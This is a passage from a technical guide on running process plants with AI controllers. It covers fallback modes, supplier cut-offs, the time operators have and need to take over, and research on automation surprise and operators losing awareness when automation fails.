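The remedy is a measurement that neither controller uses. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC suggests training staff to validate an AI's output with alternative sensors, including human senses. On the column, a field operator could compare the temperature with a local gauge once a shift, and the laboratory's purity results are another check. Engineers can also diagnose the problem from the AI's workaround. If the AI's requested temperature has been 2 °F above the target for a month, somebody should recalibrate both sensors. Engineers should then watch the AI closely, because its correction will be wrong until it has learned from new data.

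In a simulator or during a maintenance stop, a site can deliberately feed the loop a false reading and check which mode it switches to. The test passes if that mode doesn't depend on the faulty measurement.

### Too few people

When an AI takes over operators' work, a company may be tempted to cut their jobs. Suppose a site runs five columns that each need adjusting every 15 minutes, as the column at Yokkaichi did, and each round of checking and adjusting takes four minutes. Without the AI, that makes 20 rounds, or 80 minutes of work, every hour, which is more than one operator can do even with no alarms or phone calls.

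Companies may staff for the loss of one AI at a time, but if the AIs on five columns depend on one server or supplier, a failure there will stop all five. A site can check for this on paper by listing the AIs that share a server, network link or supplier, adding up the manual work needed if they all stopped at three in the morning, and comparing it with the night roster. If extra staff need two hours to arrive, the plant needs a PID or MPC mode that can hold it steady for that long.

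The live version of the test should use an ordinary shift. A trial on a weekday morning with two control engineers standing behind the operator shows that the controllers work, but not that the site can run without the AI. (A later section covers how operators lose manual skill.)

### When the supplier switches off the service

An AI that runs on a supplier's computers can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the plant. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara said it had lost access to its data and proprietary tools, according to S&P Global (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. A replacement service restored some communication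 but could not retrieve old messages and data from Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft restored the services within days of the cut-off, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported. The refinery, which can process 400,000 barrels a day, cut back its operations, but the reasons given were a shortage of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, both effects of the sanctions. None of these reports mentions a loss of plant control. The case shows that a supplier can cut off a working refinery at short notice. It also suggests that a plant would lose the AI and the instructions for replacing it on the same day if the procedures for running without the AI, the old PID settings and the engineers' phone numbers were all stored in the same cloud as the AI.

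Suppliers also drop products. Microsoft had promoted Project Bonsai as a service for building AI for industrial control systems, and its users included engineers from the chemicals business of SCG, a Thai company. OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* reported in October 2023 that Microsoft had discontinued it. Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* included a statement from Microsoft that it was working closely with customers on the transition from a related project. A withdrawal is manageable with enough notice. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* reported that Microsoft had set 1 October 2026 as the end date for Personalizer, a general service based on reinforcement learning.

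CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no persistent way in. An AI that writes setpoints from the cloud, as Google's did, fits this advice badly because it needs some route back into the plant. A copy that runs on site avoids the problem, provided it keeps working when it can't reach the supplier's licence server.

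The site can test whether the plant runs without the outside link by disconnecting it for several days. This may reveal an expired licence, a display that no longer loads or a laboratory result that used to arrive through the cloud, whereas disconnecting it for a few minutes tests only the watchdog. The contract should require notice before the supplier withdraws the service, long enough for the plant to retune and staff its next operating mode. The disconnection test matters more than this clause because no contract protects against sanctions or a government order.

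### Scheduled running without the AI

The separate checks leave gaps that a plant can find only by deliberately running without the AI. The calculation used for hidden failures in shutoff valves gives a rough idea of how often to run this test. Suppose the fallback becomes unfit about once every two years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. It would then be unfit about 21% of the time with yearly tests and about 2% of the time with monthly tests.

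Running without the AI one day a month costs about a thirtieth of its savings, but those days also let the company measure how much the AI saves. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar outside temperature and load, and a plant could match hours by feed rate and weather in the same way. Vendors' comparisons with the years before the AI was installed can't separate its effect from everything else that has changed.

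A plant testing its fallback should keep the data from the two hours after each handover. The researchers discarded these data because the previous controller's actions still affected the results. For a fallback test, those hours are the most valuable part, because they show whether the fallback can deal with the state the AI leaves behind. For example, the Trane plant had a rule against switching chillers on and off more than once in two hours. If the AI has just turned one off and the old controls follow the same rule, the plant may start the afternoon with one chiller too few.

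In a hazardous plant, the first test must be announced in advance and run below full load. The operators should bring the column to conditions well within its limits, with the SIS fully in service and engineers present, and then switch off the AI for an hour. Later tests can last longer and start from conditions closer to those the AI normally uses, then include a night shift, a hot day and a change of feed. Operators should test reactions that could run away only in the simulator until the fallback has handled them there many times. They should test again with every new version of the AI, since a retrained model may run the plant differently.

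Some plants will find that the column can't get through a planned day without the AI. These sites should limit the AI to conditions the fallback can hold. Until someone fixes the fallback, they should also treat the loss of the AI as a reason to start an orderly shutdown. That requires enough people on every shift to carry one out and enough tank space for the feed that keeps arriving.

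## How much time an operator has, and how much an operator needs

A fallback controller and a fully staffed shift help only if someone removes the AI from control before it does harm. Suppose an AI controls the cooling of an exothermic reactor that normally runs at 80 °C, and it wrongly closes the cooling valve most of the way. The temperature then rises by 2.5 °C a minute. The hazardous event occurs at 110 °C, when the contents decompose and produce gas faster than the vessel can vent it. The reactor reaches that temperature in (110 − 80) / 2.5 = 12 minutes.

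Those 12 minutes are the process safety time, which runs from the start of a fault to the hazardous event if no person or device intervenes. It depends on the fault and on the plant's operating conditions beforehand. If the AI had been holding the reactor at 90 °C, the same mistake would leave only 8 minutes. A real reactor would allow less time than this simple division suggests, because the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises.

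### Where the clock starts

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, starts the clock when the failure occurs. IEC 61511 does the same, but engineers often start it at the alarm. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the standard's definition and then estimate the time as

$$t = \frac{PV_{haz} - PV_{sp}}{dPV/dt}$$

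where *PV_haz* is the measured value at which the hazardous event occurs, *PV_sp* is the alarm setting, and the denominator is how fast the value changes. If the reactor's alarm is at 85 °C, this gives 25 / 2.5 = 10 minutes instead of 12. A designer who then subtracts the 2 minutes before the alarm has counted them twice. The opposite mistake, giving the operator all 12 minutes, is more dangerous.

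A member of the IEC 61511 committee told the Kenexis podcast (2025) that people often misuse the term. The committee was therefore drafting a new one, "maximum equipment response time", for the next edition.

EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines "operator response time" as the time between the alarm and when action is required, which is the time an operator has. Many people would take the term to mean the time an operator needs. A datasheet that lists 8 minutes under this heading could therefore mean that the operator has 8 minutes to respond or needs 8 minutes to respond.

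### The response chain

The operator is only one part of the response. On the reactor, a typical response might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The fault becomes visible | The temperature reaches the alarm at 85 °C | 2 |
| The operator notices | The operator hears the alarm and opens the reactor display | 0.5 |
| The operator diagnoses | The operator finds that the cooling valve is nearly closed and that the AI closed it | 2 |
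| The operator decides | The operator rules out a reason for the AI's move and chooses to take over | 1 |
| The operator acts | The operator presses "AI off" and commands the cooling valve to open | 0.5 |
| The valve moves | The cooling valve travels to fully open | 0.5 |
| The process responds | Cold water reaches the jacket and the temperature stops rising | 1.5 |

The response is fast enough if

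$$t_{visible} + t_{notice} + t_{diagnose} + t_{decide} + t_{act} + t_{valve} + t_{process} + \text{margin} < t_{PS}$$

where *t_PS* is the process safety time. The stages add up to 8 minutes, which leaves a margin of 4.

Opening the valve by hand matters here because, after a bumpless transfer, the fallback controller starts from the AI's nearly closed valve position and may take several minutes to open the valve. A faster "AI off" button would save very little time, since the operator spends most of the response time working out what is wrong.

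### When a typical response is fast enough but many are late

The operator's four stages take a median of 4 minutes, so half of all responses take longer. The other three stages together also take 4 minutes, which leaves the operator 8 of the 12 minutes available. The share of responses that exceed 8 minutes depends on how widely response times vary.

Response times are usually lopsided. Most cluster around a few minutes, and a few are very long because the operator follows a wrong lead or is on the phone. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is 4 minutes and 95% of responses take less than 12. The spread of the logarithm is then

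$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(12/4)}{1.645} = 0.67$$

and the share of responses that take longer than the available time *t* is

$$P(\text{late}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(t/4)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Time available to the person | Late responses |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37% |
| 8 minutes | 15% |
| 10 minutes | 8.5% |
| 20 minutes | 0.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

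The typical operator needs only half of the 8 minutes available, yet 15% of responses come too late. Setting the alarm at 82.5 °C would give the operator one more minute and reduce late responses to 11%, but would also cause more false alarms. A mechanical stop that kept the cooling valve open far enough to slow the rise to 1.1 °C a minute would give the operator over 20 minutes, and fewer than 1% of responses would be late.

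### Counting the operator as a safeguard

Process companies use layers of protection analysis to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. They multiply the yearly frequency of the initial fault by each independent safeguard's probability of failure. If the AI wrongly closes the cooling valve once in ten years, an operator fails to correct it one time in ten, and there is no other safeguard, the hazardous event happens once in 100 years.

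An operator with 8 minutes doesn't qualify for that factor of 10. Late responses alone would let the event happen once in 67 years, and some operators who respond in time will misdiagnose the fault or move the wrong valve. The designers should give the operator no credit and install an automatic trip.

A common rule of thumb in these analyses is to credit an alarm only if the operator has at least about ten minutes to respond. In the reactor example, 8.5% of responses would still be late at ten minutes. That leaves 1.5 percentage points of the 10% failure allowance for every other kind of failure, including a failed alarm and an operator who has left the room. Ten minutes is therefore reasonable only for a simple, well-practised action that people complete faster than this one.

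Akintoye and Harrow cite a stricter figure from EEMUA's alarm guide, which recommends a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for alarms that count as a layer of protection. They tested three hazards on a xylene recovery column, first with their formula and then with a dynamic simulation. In the first hazard, somebody shuts the valve on the overhead line, and the pressure rises from the alarm at 0.9 bar to the vessel's limit of 5.3 bar. The other two were an overheating compressor and a falling liquid level at the base of the column. In all three, the time available to the operator was well below the recommended minimum, so none of the alarms could count as a safeguard. Three severe faults on one column are a small sample, but an AI controlling a column could cause similar faults.

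The 0.8% figure at 20 minutes is weak support for claiming a factor of 100, because the calculation covers only lateness and depends on the far end of a curve, where almost nobody has data. ISA (2016), the automation engineers' society, questions whether anybody could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms. If the alarm comes from the DCS, protective functions there are limited to a factor of 10 anyway.

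Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?*, distinguish a safety alarm from an ordinary one by its added measure of performance. To apply this distinction, a site has to time its operators and check that the alarm doesn't use a reading that the AI can replace.

### What nuclear simulators show

Most of the measured response times come from nuclear power. The best-known early estimates are in Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Its curves show how the probability of failing to diagnose an abnormal event falls over time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Simulation and Non Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (2014) explains that the curves are lognormal and add a constant ten minutes for a second abnormal event. The curves rest entirely on expert consensus, without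 data, and a source the laboratory cites calls the timing estimates "highly speculative".

In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund, collected data at eight nuclear plants to test and improve a newer model. Idaho National Laboratory lists median times for particular actions. When the automatic trip failed, crews at pressurised water reactors took about 16 seconds to trip the reactor by hand. They took about 8 minutes to isolate the faulty steam generator after a tube ruptured, with times ranging from under 4 minutes to 17, and nearly 24 minutes to start cooling the reactor after a small or medium leak. The trip is fast because the cue is unmistakable and crews have rehearsed a single response to it.

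The average spread of the logarithm of response time ranged from 0.38 to 0.77, depending on the type of reactor and action, so the 0.67 in the example is plausible. With a median response time of 4 minutes and 8 minutes available, 3% of responses are late if the spread is 0.38 and 18% if it is 0.77.

These data supported the general shape of the curves more than any particular numbers. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared the newer model's predictions with timings from a full-scale simulator and found that the model's basic framework held. But the results were very sensitive to how the analyst classified the operators' behaviour, and the paper questioned how the model estimates the median response time.

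Two later studies, one with 14 crews and the other with 4, compared the predictions of several human reliability analysis (HRA) methods with what crews did in simulated accidents. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports large differences between crews, partly because early actions change the state of the plant and therefore the cues that crews see next. Crews also differed in teamwork, which most methods leave out.

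One of the scenarios resembles a case in which an AI substitutes a false reading. Crews lost the water supply to the steam generators and had to start emergency cooling when the level in two of the three fell below 12%. Two of the level indicators had stuck slightly above 12%, so a crew that followed the rule literally would never have started the cooling. All ten crews observed started it within 25 minutes of the generators running dry. This is encouraging, but that is a long deadline, and the control room had other instruments that contradicted the stuck ones.

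Even when no crew failed, the plausible failure probabilities spanned about three orders of magnitude. A site that times its own operators has the same problem. It needs 29 independent drills without a late response to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in ten is late, and 299 to show that fewer than one in 100 is. Few control rooms could run that many drills on one scenario, and the operators would soon recognise it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a method that models uncertainty in timing, but according to the NRC, a panel of experts still estimated the error probabilities it uses.

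### Alarms that arrive together

The reactor's alarm may be one of dozens. Louisiana State University ran two experiments on a pipeline simulator to find out how many alarms an operator can handle. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first, in which students faced one to 20 alarms in ten minutes. Their response times did not change with up to ten alarms but were significantly longer with 20. Grouping the alarms by priority helped, and Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* put the improvement at about 40% at the higher rate. The journal version, published in 2015 under the same title as Uhack's work, recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

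Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, repeated the work with 25 pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour sessions at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Their response times differed significantly between the 25-alarm and 30-alarm rates. Grouping alarms by priority had no statistically significant effect this time, although the averages were slightly better. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing article by two people involved in the research, adds that the operators took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. On the test the students had taken, the operators were about twice as fast as the students at 20 alarms but no faster at ten.

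At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a queue formed. If each alarm occupies the operator for 26 seconds, the operator clears 23 in ten minutes and leaves 7 waiting. A new alarm at the back of that queue waits about 3 minutes. The operators neglected low-priority alarms to protect their response to high- and medium-priority ones, so the delay falls on any alarm that a site has ranked too low. On the reactor, a 3-minute delay would cut the available time from 8 minutes to 5 and raise the share of late responses from 15% to 37%.

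Such rates are not unusual. Chemical Processing cites a survey in which monthly peaks averaged 31 to 50 alarms per ten minutes at 95% of the consoles. An AI that moves many loops at once could set off a similar flood. The figure of 19 to 26 seconds is also for handling individual alarms on a simulator with no other duties, so it greatly underestimates the time needed to find out why a reactor is heating up.

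### Better displays and AI assistance

A site can also reduce the time operators need. Buddaraju cites an industry study in which a redesigned display cut the time operators took to deal with plant upsets by 41%. If the same reduction applied to every response on the reactor, the median would fall from 4 minutes to 2.4 and late responses from 15% to about 3%, a larger gain than almost any change to the override button could bring.

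The evidence on AI assistance is mixed. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested four levels of support on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87 participants, most of them chemical engineering students. At the fullest level, an AI detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and showed a shortened procedure. In two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, participants with the AI reacted and recovered significantly faster than those with the same displays but no AI.

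In the third scenario, the closest to a real emergency, the reactor's cooling had failed, alarms flooded the screen, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator made the repair. The AI made no significant difference, except that participants who had it acknowledged more alarms. Filtering out the less important alarms worked better. Participants with filtering kept the reactor under control for longer and failed less often than those without. The evidence for fewer failures is fairly weak, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would look significant by chance.

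*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulated plant with 47 graduate students. AI support shortened their reaction and recovery times and lowered their reported workload, but made almost no difference to the consequences for the plant. The students were also less aware of the situation with AI support, which could matter when the AI is wrong.

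An early warning gives the operator more time without requiring a faster response. Honeywell reported that Experion Cognition gave 5 to 10 minutes of advance notice, which would cut late responses on the reactor from 15% to between 1% and 4%. This holds only if operators believe the warnings and the warnings don't come from the AI that caused the fault. Operators of an AI-run plant may start with a poorer understanding of what the plant is doing. If that doubled the median response time to 8 minutes, half the responses would be late.

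### The half-hour in nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators have avoided much of this uncertainty by assuming that operators do nothing useful at first. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the US search for a time criterion to 1978, when existing plants already relied on operators to act after certain faults. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1984) set minimum times used to decide whether an operator could perform a safety action or it had to be automatic. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes them as simple requirements for preliminary design, with conservative margins. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how to validate and track the time for each action.

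According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from the UK nuclear regulator, ONR, a plant should need no human intervention for approximately 30 minutes after operators are alerted that a safety system is needed. If analysis shows that they need longer than that to detect the fault, diagnose it and plan a response, the longer time applies. The designers must then show that the operators can finish the action in time for the safety system to work.

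ONR explains that the 30-minute rule is a design principle based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face stress and many alarms at once. The rule does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, so it is not evidence that they need 30 minutes or that they will succeed after 30.

ONR notes that the western European regulators count the time from the initiating event instead of the indication, which leaves the operator less time to act. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives, as examples, 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 for actions out in the plant. The 60-minute figure matters if the fallback requires someone to walk to a valve. Some nuclear analysts consider a fixed half-hour too conservative for mild, frequent events, and ONR accepts that simpler facilities may justify a shorter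 period.

The rule still allows operators to start a safety system at any time, but they should not be able to cancel one that is working correctly. Likewise, in an AI-run plant, the "AI off" button should work from the first second, but the safety analysis should assume that nobody presses it for the first half-hour.

### Why a driver's few seconds don't transfer

Meta-analyses of takeover studies in automated cars put the average time for a driver to take back control at a few seconds, far less than the times above. But the driver usually gets a clear request, can see the danger through the windscreen, and has only two controls that matter. Most studies also stop timing when the driver first moves the wheel or brake, before it is clear whether the response was right.

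An operator can't see the cooling water or the unreacted feed. A closed valve, a failed pump or a bad sensor could all cause the same temperature alarm, and each needs a different action. It may take several minutes for the temperature to show whether the operator chose correctly.

As an exception, ONR may allow a crane driver less than 30 minutes to respond because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and clear, and the correct response is always to stop. The nuclear crews who tripped a reactor in 16 seconds were in a similar position. An operator could press "AI off" almost as quickly if the site had a standing rule for a specific cue, such as "if the AI closes the cooling valve below 20%, take over". But the DCS can act on such a precise cue faster than an operator can.

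### Which faults a switch can answer

The examples used so far differ enormously in how much time they give a person:

| Fault | Time for a person | What should act first |
|---|---|---|
| A tank is 80% full and filling at 0.5% a second | Seconds | The guard, then the SIS |
| The AI nearly closes the reactor's cooling valve | 8 minutes | An automatic trip that stops the feed and opens the cooling valve |
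| A buffer tank will run dry in 20 minutes | About 18 minutes, if an alarm sounds at once | An operator with a clear alarm and a rehearsed action |
| The AI raises a column's target from 150 to 154 °C over an afternoon | Hours | An operator who reverts to PID control and restores the target |
| An agent replaces a correct temperature reading with a false one | Perhaps days, but without an alarm | An independent measurement, then an operator |

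A manual switch can't be the main protection when the operator has less than about 10 minutes to respond. Between 10 and 30 minutes, it can be credited with a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10, and only if the alarm is independent of the AI, the action is simple and the site has timed its operators on ordinary shifts. Beyond 30 minutes, operators seldom respond too late, but they may still misdiagnose the problem, so more time alone doesn't justify a larger factor.

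Sorting faults by speed doesn't account for how long they stay hidden. As the false temperature reading shows, an operator can't respond until a fault becomes visible, however much time the process allows. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* reports that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involved required actions that went wrong or came too late. For slow faults, spending money on a second sensor will usually do more good than spending it on a faster switch.

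## Automation surprise and loss of awareness

In the reactor example, the operator spent far longer working out what the AI had done than pressing the button. An AI controller tends to make that diagnosis harder, because people who no longer run a process know less about its current state. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with pilots, and they distinguish several effects that people in plants often group together as complacency.

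### Five effects

An *automation surprise* occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Suppose the distillation column is two degrees too cold and the AI cuts the steam from 62% to 50%. The AI may be right, because warmer feed is about to arrive, but the operator sees it reducing heat to a column that is already too cold. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI were reacting to moves like this.

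A *mode error* is an action that would be correct if the system were in another mode. Take a tank with a level controller on its outlet valve. In manual, typing 40 opens the valve to 40%. In automatic, the same entry sets the target level to 40%. If the tank is 70% full, an operator who mistakes automatic for manual will drain nearly half its contents. At first nothing looks wrong, because the valve opens as expected.

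*Being out of the loop* means not having an up-to-date understanding of the process because something else has been controlling it. An operator may know which mode the column is in but not that the feed became heavier at two o'clock, or that the AI has raised the reflux three times since.

*Complacency* is checking less than the risk warrants because the automation has been reliable. For example, an operator who is supposed to compare the column's temperature with a local gauge once a shift stops after the two have agreed for a year. People overuse the word after accidents, because even a sensible operator will rarely check an AI that goes wrong once in several years, and will sometimes check too late. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that nobody can diagnose complacency without working out how often the operator should have looked.

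*Loss of manual skill* affects even an alert, fully informed operator. Someone who used to settle the column with two small valve moves now needs ten and overshoots with most of them.

The effects need different remedies, and neither can replace the other. Simulator training helps operators who are out of practice, and a clearer mode display helps them see what the AI has been doing.

### Bainbridge's argument

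The classic explanation of how automation produces these effects comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, whose controllers were then far simpler than today's. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they know how to automate.
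2. The operator gets the remaining tasks, chiefly watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. The sense of how far and when to move a valve fades most.
4. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they recall it slowly if they seldom use it.
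5. It requires a picture of the plant's present state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.
6. Takeovers happen when something is wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than usual and less work.

She concluded that automation gives people a task that only somebody already controlling the process could do.

Monitoring the automation is also hard. People can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so plants need alarms, and then somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. The operator also has no good way to check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to make better decisions than the operator does. Checking a trained controller is even harder than checking the controllers of 1983, because engineers could read the rules those controllers followed.

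Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned on manual ones. Yokkaichi will face the same problem when the people who used to run the column by hand retire, because their successors may never have done it.

How much the third premise matters depends on the fallback. If a well-tuned PID controller takes over from the AI, operators don't have to steer valves by hand, but they still have to judge whether it is controlling the process adequately. Hand skills also appear to be more durable than Bainbridge feared. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding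 what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If plant operators are similar, the fourth and fifth premises are more worrying than the third.

Bainbridge recommended making shutdown automatic where it is simple and cheap. Elsewhere, she said operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers dismiss that idea, practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators should also practise general ways of solving problems.

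She wanted displays to show target values next to the measured ones, and automation to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. She also argued that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can keep up with, even if that makes it less efficient. Applying this requirement strictly would exclude most trained AI controllers.

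Her last irony is that the automation that least often needs operators to step in may require the largest investment in training them, because it gives them the least practice. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no manager was present. This kept them in practice, though management presumably saw it as a discipline problem.

### Pilots and cockpit modes

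Most evidence on surprises and mode errors comes from aviation. In 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with events designed to test their understanding of the flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a programmed route. The pilots managed the standard situations, but they had gaps in their knowledge of the system and difficulty tracking which mode was active. These problems mattered most when something unusual required a quick response.

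Sarter and Woods then studied the Airbus A320, whose automation does more on its own. They collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation and later observed crews in a full simulated flight. Pilots still made mode errors, and the greater autonomy seemed to create more situations in which they could intervene late or not at all.

A mode error can look small, as it did in the crash of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, where the same two digits meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

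Displaying the mode doesn't guarantee that anyone sees it. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a study published in 2007. The pilots looked at basic flight data much more than at the mode indicators, and they often missed changes that the automation made by itself. Control room operators would probably also watch the temperature more closely than a small label reading "AI".

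A column with one AI has far fewer modes than a cockpit, but if operators can remove the AI from each of five groups of loops separately, there are 32 possible combinations. Somebody coming on shift can't infer from the temperatures which one is active.

### Recovering when the automation fails

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment on being out of the loop. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The help ranged from none to full automation, and then the system failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poorer situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to come next. Participants had taken in the basic information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness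 to the participants' passive role, and found that it was smaller in people who had kept some control over the decisions.

A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had more mixed results. People recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them, but they reported less workload and showed better awareness when it made the decisions.

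In 2014 Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation. For example, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that an alarm that identifies the critical situation is more automated than one that only signals trouble, and one that also advises a response is more automated still. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 that every increase lowered it.

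| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24, just short of statistical significance |

A higher degree of automation tends to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it after the automation fails. People call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In those experiments, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, though the −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments. An AI that recommends valve positions has already crossed that boundary, and one that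 moves the valves is well past it.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these findings hold for experts. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students, and that these four show no consistent effect. Only one of the four measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. In their own data from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, the degree of automation had no effect on routine performance. Awareness improved as the automation carried out more of the procedures, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they traced their disillusionment to simulator studies that began in the 1990s, many of them at the Halden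 research centre in Norway.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published the full challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected that the simulator study had too little statistical power and problems with its measures, and that it gave too little weight to the operators' own reports. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their position.

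Students with a few hours' training are poor stand-ins for people with ten years in a control room, but a study of a few expert crews can easily miss a moderate effect. A plant should assume that the trade-off exists until evidence from its own operators shows otherwise. If the assumption is wrong, the plant will have spent some money on displays and training it didn't strictly need.

### The Politecnico di Torino experiments

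The most relevant work on process plants comes from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners, whose simulated formaldehyde plant the previous section introduced. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) make the main comparison in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. They recruited 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-three worked with alarms and on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also had an AI that advised them but did not control the plant.

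The AI had two parts. A probability model built from the plant's physical equations detected the fault, forecast up to ten minutes ahead and recommended a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then suggested an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

As in the team's other analyses, the AI sped up responses to the simpler faults but did not clearly speed up responses to the cooling emergency. When the tank's pressure control failed, participants with the AI took their first corrective action after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for those without it.

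The effect on workload is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire, completed after each scenario, did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the six components, only frustration was lower with the AI. A follow-up paper, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), used measurements from 41 participants. Those with the AI had pupils 5% to 9% smaller, a statistically significant difference, but pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the team concluded that the AI reduced the load. But pupils also get smaller when people are less engaged, and Abbas and colleagues accept that this could explain the eye data.

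The awareness results are the hardest to interpret. The groups did not differ significantly in how participants rated their own awareness. But the AI group scored significantly worse when the researchers asked each participant three questions during a scenario and rated the answers from 1 to 5.

The two groups got different questions, however, so any difference in their scores proves little. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions. Participants without the AI had to say which of two alarms needed checking first, and later why one of them had gone off. Participants with the AI had to say what its message was about, and later whether its suggestion was clear.

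The last question, though, appears to have been the same for everybody. After the participants intervened, the researchers asked them what would now change in the system and why. The AI group scored significantly lower on this question too, so part of the finding still holds. The students with the AI seem to have been worse at predicting the consequences of what they had just done, which is a serious weakness in anyone who may have to continue without it. The researchers knew which group each participant was in when they scored the answers, so somebody should repeat the test with scorers who don't know this.

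One possible reason, based on the eye tracking, is that participants with the AI looked mainly at its suggestion and the control they had to adjust during the critical alarm, and less at the written procedure. They also opened fewer detailed plant displays. This is efficient if the advice is right. Bainbridge wondered in 1983 whether people would learn much about a process from information so well presented that they didn't have to think about it.

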